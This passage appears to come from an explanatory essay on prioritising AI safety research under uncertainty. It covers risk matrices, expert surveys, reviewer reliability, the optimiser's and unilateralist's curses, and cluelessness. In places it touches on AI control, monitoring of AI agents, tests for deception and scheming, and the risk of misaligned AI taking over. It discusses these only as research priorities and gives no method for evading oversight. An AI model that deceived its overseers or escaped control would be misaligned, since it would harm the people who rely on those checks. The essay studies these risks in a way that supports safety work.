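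Barsalou compared the old and new methods on 10,000 simulated combinations of ratings. The old method required action when the risk priority number was 100 or more, which was true of 5,141 combinations. The new method rated a similar total as high (3,199) or medium (2,076) priority. But it gave a low rating to 625 combinations with risk priority numbers of 100 or more, and a high rating to 249 with numbers below 100. Barsalou thinks the new method directs effort to the failures with the worst consequences. The simulation included no real products or failures, so it cannot show whether the new method prevents more of them.

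### When a risk matrix is worse than chance

A risk matrix is a simpler tool that sorts each hazard into categories by how likely and how severe it is, then assigns a priority to each pair of categories. Companies and governments use these matrices to assess risks in areas as different as road building and terrorism. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. When the more severe hazards are less likely, following the matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

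Suppose a risk matrix measures probability and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each at 0.5. It rates a hazard low if both numbers are below 0.5, medium if one is above and high if both are. Suppose also that each hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
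| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

Hazard B has more than twice the expected loss of the others but gets the lowest rating. A hazard with probability p has an expected loss of p(0.75 − p), which is greatest when p is 0.375. Hazards near that point have a moderate probability and would cause a moderate loss, so the matrix rates them low. In this example, every hazard rated low has an expected loss above 0.125, and every hazard rated medium has one below 0.125. Anyone who uses the matrix to choose between a low and a medium hazard will therefore be wrong every time, while a coin flip would be right half the time.

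Across Critch's ten areas as a whole, the helpful ones also tend to be neglected, unlike in the example. But among the four areas that remain after the elimination, any area that scores higher than another in one column scores lower than it in a different column. Ten-point scores are finer than the example's two categories, so the errors should be smaller, but they could still easily reverse the order of areas as close as interpretability and agent foundations, whose plain sums are 20 and 19.

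### When rough scores are good enough

Many people know about these problems and still use rough scores. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises risk matrices but acknowledges that they are simple and intuitive, and that people praise them most when there is little or no data. People comparing research areas by their effect on human extinction are usually in that position. If they refused to give scores, they would still make the same judgements, but nobody else could check them.

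Scores make disagreements easy to find. Critch's 1s for robustness and preference learning gave Christiano and Shah something definite to dispute, and the discussion soon turned to the assumptions about deployment and risk behind the scores. If Critch had written only that these areas were of limited use, the same people might not have objected. The LessWrong reviewer was unsure whether Critch was right and did not expect everyone to end up agreeing, but wanted other senior researchers with very different views to publish similar assessments.

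A table also forces its author to consider every included area on every criterion. Someone writing an essay on accountability could praise the subject without considering what a newcomer would learn from it, but Critch had to fill in that cell and wrote a 3. This doesn't help with areas the author leaves out, and Critch's table had no row for alignment, the subject that caused the most argument.

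Scores are also quick to use. Critch's essay takes about an hour to read and the table about a minute, so the table helps readers decide which parts of the essay to read closely. Someone who reads only the table will miss the reasons for the scores.

80,000 Hours adds that estimating numbers tests how well people understand a problem and can reveal large differences they would otherwise miss. But it warns that different assumptions can greatly change the result, so it looks at other evidence before recommending a problem.

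This defence holds when people use the scores to decide what to examine next and can easily correct a mistake. A student with a free month could spend a week reading about each of the four remaining areas, and might lose a week if Critch's scores were slightly wrong. The defence also holds when every reasonable rule gives the same answer, as with preference learning, which is last or next to last in the first four columns of totals and never near the top.

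The defence fails when somebody bases a large decision directly on the totals. Suppose a funder divides $10 million among the ten areas in proportion to their scores. Under H + E + N, preference learning gets about $410,000 and interpretability $1.4 million. Under H × E × N, preference learning gets about $31,000 and interpretability $2.2 million. Critch's judgements are the same in both cases, but preference learning gets 13 times as much money under the first rule. Cox similarly argued that nobody can allocate resources effectively on the basis of the categories in a risk matrix.

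A student choosing a doctorate is in a similar position to the funder, since a four-year commitment is hard to reverse. The student can still use the table to see how the options differ: Critch thought interpretability much more helpful, and agent foundations more educational and more neglected. Before weighing those differences, the student would need to know whether the 3 for agent foundations means a small benefit, no effect or a net harm, and whether a careful choice of project could avoid any harm.

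## How far the scorers can be trusted

Even if Critch had said exactly what each point was worth, the scores would still be one person's judgement, and he chose not to defer to colleagues when scoring. One check is to ask many more people, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, did in the winter of 2024–25.

### The 2025 expert survey

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, but only 53 did. Respondents picked the categories they knew best and rated their agreement with two statements about each sub-area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability,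 was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The team multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. Multiplying ratings of this kind is questionable. They ranked the 76 sub-areas that had at least three ratings on both questions. The table lists the top six, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
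|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting emergent capabilities (new abilities that appear as models grow) | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
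| Finding hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

Practical testing ranked high and theory ranked low. The two sub-areas closest to agent foundations ranked 53rd and 59th. Interpretability ranged from 13th, for checking whether its methods work, to 60th, for analysing individual features and circuits inside a network. A single score for interpretability, like the one in Critch's table, doesn't show that range.

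Critch gave fairness 6 and accountability 8 for helpfulness, but neither appears in the ranking because too few people rated them. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research, the subject of METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic, are also missing. These gaps reflect who answered the survey in early 2025 and are not evidence about the merits of the work.

The scores also depend on the definitions. An area could earn a 5 for preventing accidents that kill a few hundred people, even if it didn't affect the risk of extinction. The $10 million budget favours cheap projects. Access control, which limits who can reach a model's weights, got 4.75 for importance, as much as testing for deception, but only 2.75 for tractability, and it came 44th. A government with a billion dollars to spend might rank it near the top.

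Forecasting emergent capabilities came first, but its position was fragile because only three people rated its importance. All three gave it a 5. If one of them had answered 4, the score would have been 4.67 × 4.25 = 19.83, which would have put it third, and a 3 would have put it sixth. The score for finding hidden capabilities is much more reliable, because 16 people rated it and mostly agreed. Even so, the spread of their answers implies a standard error (the typical error from having only a sample of raters) of about 0.8 points, and five other areas score within 0.8 points of it.

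The survey didn't ask about harm. Importance corresponds roughly to B in the equation for choosing an area, but nothing in the survey corresponds to C. In the comments, one respondent worried that dual-use advances could offset the safety benefits of the area that ranked first, and suggested directing support to independent researchers and academic labs. Others pointed out that monitoring AI agents, which ranked fourth, overlaps with ordinary surveillance, and wanted it kept out of governments' direct control. These warnings had no separate effect on the scores.

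The averages also hide disagreement. The variance of the ratings, a measure of their spread, would average 2 if people chose among the five answers at random. The actual variance, averaged over the two questions, was highest for building verifiable and robust AI architectures (2.80), feature and circuit analysis (2.56), datacentre security (2.21) and limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks (2.00). The rest of the ten most disputed areas included three kinds of hardware security and the foundations of interpretability.

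Twelve people rated the importance of verifiable architectures, with an average of 3.92 and a variance of 2.63. Only two sets of answers fit those figures. In both, at least seven people gave a 5, at least three gave a 1 or a 2, and nobody gave a 3. Almost none of the twelve expressed the mild support that a funder might infer from the average.

O'Brien and colleagues had hoped for more responses and ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. Respondents suggested 16 research directions that were missing from the list. The survey is good evidence that people who work on evaluating and monitoring AI think more money would help, but weak evidence about which of the leading areas is best.

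### Experts rating their own fields

The survey team recruited mainly by inviting researchers whose papers it had chosen as examples of each sub-area, and encouraged respondents to rate only what they knew well. Specialists understand the technical obstacles better than outsiders, but many of those rating a field had probably chosen to build a career in it. Because the survey was anonymous, the team could not check whether respondents favoured their own work.

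Specialists can overrate their field without being vain or dishonest, because people who overrate a field are more likely to join it. Suppose a field deserves a 5 out of 10, and researchers estimate its value with random errors with a standard deviation of 2. If only those who rate it above 7 join, the members' average rating will be about 8. Asking more members will not bring the average down, because the researchers with lower estimates did not join.

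This is a reason to discount the survey's most hopeful finding, that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues took it as a strong signal for funders, but people who had chosen their fields because they thought them promising would probably have given the same answers even if they were wrong.

If everyone overrated their field by the same amount, the ranking would stay mostly the same. Uneven bias would change it more. For example, an area that deserved a 4 on both questions would score 16 and tie for 19th place, but if only its raters added half a point to each answer, it would score 20.25 and come second.

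Not every group scored its subject generously, however. The study of loss landscapes, which examines how a network's errors change as training adjusts it, had the lowest score in the ranking. Its three raters gave it an average of 2.00 for importance and 2.33 for tractability. They may value the subject for reasons that have little to do with safety.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that future surveys ask respondents for their areas of expertise. Analysts could then compare insiders' ratings with those of people in neighbouring fields. Outsiders are also self-selected, since some stayed out because they thought little of the field. But in the example their average rating would be 4.4, much closer to the true value of 5 than the insiders' average of 8, because most researchers are outsiders.

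### When scorers disagree

Hendrycks and Mazeika published marks of one to three dots for 12 research problems and called the marks rough estimates. Three of the problems overlap with areas that Critch had scored two years earlier.

| Problem | Importance | Neglect | Tractability | Nearest area in Critch's table | Critch's helpfulness | Critch's neglect, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
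| Transparency | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Interpretability | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Nine of the 12 problems got the top mark for importance and none got the lowest, so their ranking depends mostly on the other two marks. Transparency has the lowest product of the three marks and the joint lowest sum. In Critch's table, interpretability comes first under both calculations. A student who had read only one table could reasonably have made the opposite choice from a student who had read only the other.

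Part of the difference comes from the definitions. Hendrycks and Mazeika defined importance as the amount of risk that substantial progress would remove, while Critch's helpfulness also counts the harm from likely uses. Someone could agree with both scores if they believed that a perfect anomaly detector would prevent many disasters, but that companies would mostly use progress towards one to release products sooner. The scorers may also disagree less about neglect than it seems, because Hendrycks and Mazeika meant how little people had explored a problem, while Critch meant how much progress was missing.

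Both sides would have to score the same project under the same definition to find out how much real disagreement remains. Their scores might still be far apart. Hendrycks and Critch co-authored a 2021 paper on aligning AI with shared human values, so differences like these can persist between people who have worked on the same problem.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) used a workshop of 14 participants to refine and score a list of priorities. Seven other experts then judged how difficult each would be to put into practice. Using separate people stops one person's enthusiasm for a topic from influencing both judgements, though workshop participants can still persuade each other.

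*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study with 272 experts, about five times as many as the 2025 survey had. The experts gave ratings, saw a summary of the group's answers and could then revise their own. But they prioritised risks rather than research, and a grave risk may have no promising line of research. For *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), conference participants commented on a draft over several rounds, and the organisers aimed to keep the points of broad agreement. A student can learn from it what few researchers object to, but it is less useful for finding disputes like the one over verifiable architectures.

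Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also make people's errors more alike. If ten people score an area, each with a standard error of 2, and their errors are independent, their average has a standard error of about 0.6. If half the variance of the errors is common to all ten, for example because they all trust the same forecast, the standard error of the average is about 1.5, and adding more people cannot bring it below 1.4. This is a point in favour of Critch's refusal to defer, because a score that copies other people's opinions adds little to an average that already includes them.

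### Agreement among grant reviewers

Funders face a similar problem when scientists score research proposals for them. Pier and colleagues recreated the US National Institutes of Health's review process and compared 43 reviewers' ratings of the same 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that individual reviewers were consistent, but that they differed from one another in how they translated the number of weaknesses into a score.

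Reviewers may agree more when applications vary more in quality. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability, between 0.50 and 0.65 for the average of several reviewers. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. Earlier studies put it at 0.17 to 0.37 for a single reviewer.

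If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Number of raters | If one rater's reliability is 0.17 | If one rater's reliability is 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

Researchers commonly call 0.75 good, and reaching it takes between 6 and 15 reviewers. If people agree about research areas roughly as well as they do about grants, the first row applies to Critch's table, the second to the importance of forecasting emergent capabilities, and the last to finding hidden capabilities. Research areas may differ from each other more than grant applications do, in which case all these figures would be higher.

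Replacing unusually harsh or generous reviewers would not help much. Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable differences between reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. They expected clearer criteria and more structured forms to bring modest gains.

Choosing more specialised reviewers may not help either. Reviewers chosen for their subject knowledge disagreed slightly more than general panel members, although the team had predicted the reverse. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found the same tendency in pairs of reviewers. The pairs agreed 81–82% of the time on whether the weaker applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the best ones. Choosing a research area may be similar. Critch's scores could rule out six areas for first place, but ranking the other four took finer judgements, the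 kind reviewers make least reliably.

Some disagreement is useful, since people with different backgrounds notice different faults. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a literature review that found peer review to be, at best, a weak predictor of how research will perform. Funders can wait a few years and see what their grants produced, but they can't check scores for existential risk this way, because nobody can observe whether a research area prevented extinction.

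### The optimiser's curse

Someone who always picks the area with the highest score will be disappointed on average, even if the scorers have no bias. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. Suppose ten areas are all truly worth 5, and each score has a normally distributed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The highest of ten such errors is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the top score will average 5 + 2 × 1.54 = 8.1. A student who relies on that score will overestimate the area's value by an average of 3.1.

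Comparing more options increases the average overestimate of the top-scoring one. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an average overestimate of 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options and about 2 for thirty.

The curse is milder when the options really differ in value. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) considered three options whose true values are equal steps apart. With steps of one standard deviation of the error, picking the option with the highest estimate finds the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 standard deviations. With steps of three standard deviations, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper had understated the 0.54 figure as 0.22.

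The remedy is to shrink each score towards a prior, which is the value one would have expected before seeing the score:

adjusted score = prior + α × (score − prior)

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

If the true values vary as much as the errors, α is a half, and the score of 8.1 shrinks to about 6.5 with a prior of 5. If all the areas are truly equal, α is zero and every score shrinks to 5, which is correct in the example.

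Critch's ten helpfulness scores average 4.6, with a variance of 7.6. If his errors had a standard deviation of 2 (a variance of 4), about 3.6 of that variance would reflect real differences between the areas. α would then be 0.47. The 8s for interpretability and accountability would shrink to about 6.2, and the two 1s would rise to 2.9. This calculation treats the points on his scale as equal steps, and the size of his errors is a guess.

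Shrinking the scores does not change their order when all are equally uncertain. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is excessive optimism, not bad decisions. But decisions can also be bad when some options are much more uncertain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated 30 charities and made the errors in the estimates four times as large for half of them. The two halves were equally good on average. The top-scoring charity in the more uncertain half had a higher estimate than the top-scoring charity in the other half 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. After shrinking, the charity from the less uncertain half had the higher estimate 90% of the time, and choosing the higher estimate was right about 75% of the time.

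The 2025 survey's rankings fit this effect. Eight of the 76 ranked areas had only three ratings for importance. They include the top two and the bottom three, and none ranks between 13th and 67th. Chance probably doesn't explain all of this, because the bottom three are all branches of deep learning theory and may deserve their low places.

Shrinking the survey's averages toward priors changes the ranking. The calculation below uses the overall averages of the ranked areas as priors, 3.8 for importance and 3.5 for tractability. It assumes an error of 1 point in a single rating and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the areas' true values, and both figures are invented.

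| Sub-area | Published promise | Promise after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting emergent capabilities | 21.25 | 16.7 |
| Testing for help with weapons | 20.22 | 16.1 |
| Testing for deception | 20.19 | 16.6 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 19.70 | 17.6 |
| Finding hidden capabilities | 18.59 | 17.5 |

Monitoring AI agents, which had nine raters, moves into first place, just ahead of finding hidden capabilities, which had sixteen. Different assumptions would change the totals, but the totals for areas with few raters would always shrink the most.

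Nobody knows the spread of the true values, and the choice of prior matters. A reader who expected a typical area to be worth 3 would shrink the 8.1 to about 5.5 instead of 6.5. titotal adds that errors shared by several options weaken the curse, so anyone who ignores this will correct too much. For these reasons, GiveWell, which evaluates charities, makes no explicit correction. But it multiplies the estimated benefit of treating children for worms by 0.13, because most of the evidence comes from a single experiment. A funder could apply a similar discount to a research area whose case rests on one person's forecast.

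### The unilateralist's curse

A related problem arises when many people consider the same project and any one of them can go ahead alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that harmful projects then happen too often, even if everyone wants only the common good.

Suppose ten researchers have each discovered a method that would do more harm than good if anyone published it. Each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as beneficial. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. With N people who each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance is

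1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With 20 people it is 88%. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, just as the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win the auction and pay too much.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two in 1859, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

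Joining a research area is usually less drastic than releasing the rabbits, because one more researcher changes only a little. Publishing a dual-use result is closer to releasing them. But if people join a harmful area only when they think it is beneficial, everyone who joins it will have misjudged it, and will rate it highly when asked.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They could share their evidence and try to agree. If they cannot talk, each could estimate the project's value assuming that everyone else had decided against it. In one version of their model, where the errors in people's estimates are as large as the real differences between projects, four people should each act only if the project looks at least one standard deviation better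 than neutral.

The ten researchers could instead vote, and publish only when at least six are in favour. If their errors are independent, this cuts the chance of a mistaken publication from 65% to about 1 in 6,800, but it gives little protection if all ten rely on the same wrong assumption. A vote among those who could publish a method also leaves out some of its most likely opponents, because people who thought it dangerous may never have learned enough to develop it.

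Scientists have sometimes agreed to hold back from research. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

One objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored their peers. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most others with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They also suggest that past scholars were too deferential for other reasons, so acting alone helped correct for this. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so this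 reason for acting alone may be weaker.

By the same arithmetic, independence helps when a project is good. If each of ten people has only a 30% chance of recognising a valuable and neglected idea, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will pursue it. Conformity is therefore worthwhile mainly when one person's mistake could do serious harm that others cannot undo. A single veto can also do damage, for example when a useful safety project needs the approval of every member of a committee.

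Bostrom and colleagues sum up one version of their advice as "comply in action, defy in thought". By that advice, Critch was right to publish scores that many colleagues thought wrong, because others could respond to them. The same advice implies that a researcher who is the only one who thinks a dangerous method is safe to publish should wait.

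## Choosing an agenda when the estimates are uncertain

A researcher who distrusts the scores still has to choose, and can do so with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, the researcher could compare two research areas, P and Q, using the equation V = m(B − C) + L, with m set to 1 for both and values in invented units.

| Area | Benefit B | Harm C | Learning L | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
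| P | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 20 | 15 | 2 | 7 |

Q looks nearly twice as good with its harm estimated at 15, but the two areas tie if the harm is actually 18. An error of a fifth is small for a forecast of who will use research and what they will do with it. Q's net benefit is a small difference between two large effects, so a modest error in either can eliminate it.

### Which estimate to improve first

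In a sensitivity analysis, one works out how far each estimate would have to move, with the others fixed, before the choice changed.

| Estimate | Present value | Value at which P and Q tie | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of P | 4 | 7 | +75% |
| Harm of P | 1 | −2 | Impossible |
| Learning in P | 1 | 4 | +300% |
| Benefit of Q | 20 | 17 | −15% |
| Harm of Q | 15 | 18 | +20% |
| Learning in Q | 2 | −1 | Impossible |

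The researcher should therefore study Q's benefit and harm first. Finding out whether P's benefit is really 3 or 5 would waste time, because Q stays ahead in both cases. Crowding could also make P the better choice, if P's m stays at 1 but Q has so many researchers that its m is below 0.4.

Suppose that B, C and L could each be wrong by a quarter in either direction. P is then worth between 2.5 and 5.5, and Q between −2.25 and 16.25. Those extremes are unlikely, because every error would have to shift the total in the same direction. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of a fifth of each estimate, Q has a 72% chance of being the better choice and an 8% chance of having a negative value. P's chance of having a negative value is close to zero.

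Errors in benefit and harm may not be independent, though. If more people use Q's results than expected, both might rise by a fifth, to 24 and 18, and Q would be worth 8. If fewer do, both might fall by a fifth, and Q would still be worth 6. But if companies take up the results and regulators ignore them, the benefit might fall to 16 while the harm rises to 18, and Q would be worth nothing. A researcher considering Q should therefore worry more about who will use the results than about the number of users.

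### Acting on the best estimate

The simplest policy is to choose Q, because 7 is more than 4. Avoiding Q would not avoid uncertainty, since whatever the researcher does instead will also have uncertain effects. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a general version of this view, in which each person settles on a probability for every relevant outcome, by whatever means, and then picks the action with the highest expected value. Everyone gets an answer this way, though people with the same evidence may get different ones. Greaves grants that this view may turn out to be correct.

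Forecasters who put precise numbers on unfamiliar political questions usually beat chance, but unlike people who score research areas by their effect on extinction, they learn within months or years whether they were right.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to taking such estimates at face value. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the old one more. To account for this, a beer-ranking website adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer, each at the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the old one 4.70.

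The website had no formal reason for choosing ten. Karnofsky believed it had once used a larger number, and that lesser-known beers overtook mainstream ones when the website lowered it. The choice between P and Q is just as sensitive to this kind of assumption. Suppose the researcher expects a typical area to be worth 2, and shrinks each total towards 2, with larger adjustments for totals with larger errors.

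| How much areas truly differ (standard deviation) | P after shrinking | Q after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

Someone who thinks that areas differ little should choose P, and someone who thinks they differ a lot should choose Q, even if the two people agree on every estimate in the first table.

A rough estimate of a huge benefit can count for less than a rough estimate of a modest one. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has an error as large as X itself. The adjusted value is

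X / (X² + 1)

The formula gives 0.5 for an estimate of 1, about 0.1 for an estimate of 10 and about 0.01 for an estimate of 100. GiveWell uses it to argue against the view that preventing extinction must be the best cause, however small the chance of success. The formula works only if the error grows in proportion to the estimate and extremely valuable actions are as rare as a normal distribution implies. If a few problems are thousands of times as good to work on as others, large estimates should be discounted less.

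Karnofsky was more confident in the intuitions behind this argument than in the formula, and doubted that people could usually make the adjustment by explicit calculation. GiveWell preferred charities with strong evidence that they did a lot of good over charities with weak evidence that they did far more. That preference favours P. But hardly any research area has strong evidence that it reduces existential risk, and a researcher who insists on such evidence may end up working on whatever is easiest to measure.

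### When even the sign is unknown

For some work, people cannot agree whether the net effect is good or bad. Greaves separates two kinds of ignorance about consequences. The first, "simple" cluelessness, is harmless because the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. For example, helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds and so changes which children they conceive, and one of those children might become a dictator. But not helping her could just as easily lead to a dictator, so there is no reason to think either outcome more likely.

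Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are reasons to expect one action to have much better long-run effects than another, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Alignment research also fits this description, as the dispute between Critch and Christiano illustrates.

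Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the researcher knows only that Q's harm is between 12 and 20. Q is then worth between 2 and 10, while P is worth 4. Under a liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set, so the researcher may choose either area. Under a restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative is better on any probability in the set. This rule forbids both areas, because each is better than the other on some of the probabilities.

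Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, takes the problem further. People are unaware of many possible consequences and understand others only in outline. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers futures in which people get nothing and futures in which they keep 1% of the reachable universe. DiGiovanni's argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one action for the sake of everyone's welfare, a person needs reason to think that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
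2. A person whose understanding of the consequences is coarse enough has no such reason.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences, across all of space and time, is that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other, though people can still have other reasons to be honest or compassionate.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies the argument to AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. In the example, control work could lower the chance that misaligned AI systems take over and colonise space by up to 2 percentage points, or raise it by up to 1 point, for instance by making AI companies complacent. DiGiovanni made up these numbers, but argues that the evidence doesn't justify a narrower range. Control work could then do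 good or harm, depending on which value in the range is used.

DiGiovanni has two doubts about control. The first is whether a future run by people would be better for the universe than one run by misaligned AI. A researcher who aims to prevent human extinction has already answered that question. The second is whether the work would make a takeover less likely without causing some other disaster, such as a war between great powers. This second doubt applies fully to existential safety, and is the same uncertainty about B and C that makes Q fragile.

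#### Replies to the argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni collects many objections. The philosopher William MacAskill and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares think that unknown effects should cancel out, since nobody knows whether they help or harm. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new way for a project to backfire should change what people expect of the effects they haven't discovered, and that it would be a coincidence if the balance stayed exactly even. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, points out that people also face unknown effects in ordinary decisions and are not clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni answers that people understand ordinary decisions much better and have a record of success in them.

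In August 2026, a contest for critiques of the argument drew 76 essays. The judges awarded prizes but withheld the largest, worth up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

One prizewinner, Magnus Vinding, objected that a single probability can rule out a preference between two options even when all the others give the same ranking. Vinding proposed degrees of preference. One example he gave was the difference between the midpoints of two ranges divided by the sum of their half-widths. With ranges of 2.5 to 5.5 for P and −2.25 to 16.25 for Q, this gives 3 ÷ 10.75, or about 0.28 in favour of Q. A value of 1 would mean the ranges only just touched. The judge Jesse Clifton found the idea interesting but thought the edges of real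 ranges are too vague for even this much precision.

If DiGiovanni is right, the argument gives a researcher no more reason to avoid Q than to choose it, so it cannot support caution by itself. But it leaves more room for moral rules that don't depend on adding up all the consequences, such as a rule against exposing people to grave danger without their consent.

### Declining work that may do serious harm

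Such a rule might forbid any project with more than a 5% chance of doing net harm. Q has an 8% chance and fails this test, while P passes easily. The case for the rule is that extinction is irreversible and the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it. The rule also guards against the unilateralist's curse.

In this example, following the rule gives up an expected 3 units. Following it strictly could give up far more, because Critch and Krueger found hardly any research directions without possible bad effects. The test must also compare the project with what would happen otherwise. If a company would publish the same method next month, declining to publish it prevents at most a month of harm.

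In *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, David Krueger writes that he avoided ambitious projects that might have been very good for his career because he worried about speeding up AI. Each time, he saw someone else do the work soon afterwards, so his restraint probably delayed those projects very little. But they were mainstream ideas that many people could have had, and declining an unusual project may delay it by years.

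### Options that are good under many assumptions

Another policy is to look for work that does some good whichever forecast is right. Simon Friederich, a philosopher who replied to Greaves, draws on David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causes. An insensitive cause would have the same effect even if many other circumstances were different. A test that shows when a model is deceiving its examiners might be useful to a cautious company, a regulator or the public. A tool for verifying treaties is more sensitive, because it helps only if governments want a treaty.

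But the option that never fails badly can be a poor choice for a whole community. Wei Dai argues that solving well-understood safety problems is less valuable if company leaders would have waited for the solutions. In this invented example, project X deals with obscure problems, Y deals with well-understood ones, and Z does moderately well whether or not leaders would have waited.

| Project | Value if leaders wait | Value if leaders go ahead |
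|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 4 | 4 |
| Half the researchers on X, half on Y | 5 | 5 |

Splitting the researchers between X and Y is better than Z in both cases, even though Z looks safest to somebody who has no idea what leaders will do. Z is also never the best single project, because at least one of X and Y has an expected value of 5 or more, whatever the probabilities.

Elliott Thornley won first prize in the contest with an argument of this kind. Thornley held that people can rule out an action that is not best on any reasonable set of probabilities, because some mixture of other actions beats it on all of them, and recommended choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one set. Clifton thought this was very weak support for an action. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one set of probabilities and terrible on another, which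 favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

### A portfolio for the community

One person would have to toss a coin to mix X and Y, but a community can divide its members between them. If everyone were sure of a 70% chance that leaders would wait, putting all the researchers on X would give an expected 7 units per researcher. An even split would give 5, a loss of 2, but would guard against total failure. The loss is smaller, and may disappear, if later recruits to an area add less than the first ones.

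Finding out which subjects have too few researchers is more useful than spreading one's own work across several subjects, which isn't necessary. If 90 of 100 researchers already work on subject Y, the next one can improve the balance by working on subject X, even if they think Y is slightly more promising on average.

Spreading effort protects against missed benefits much better than against irreversible harm. If ten projects each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%, and success in the others would not undo the harm. A community that wants to spread its effort should therefore exclude the projects with the gravest risks before it divides people among the rest.

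### Why the project can matter more than the area

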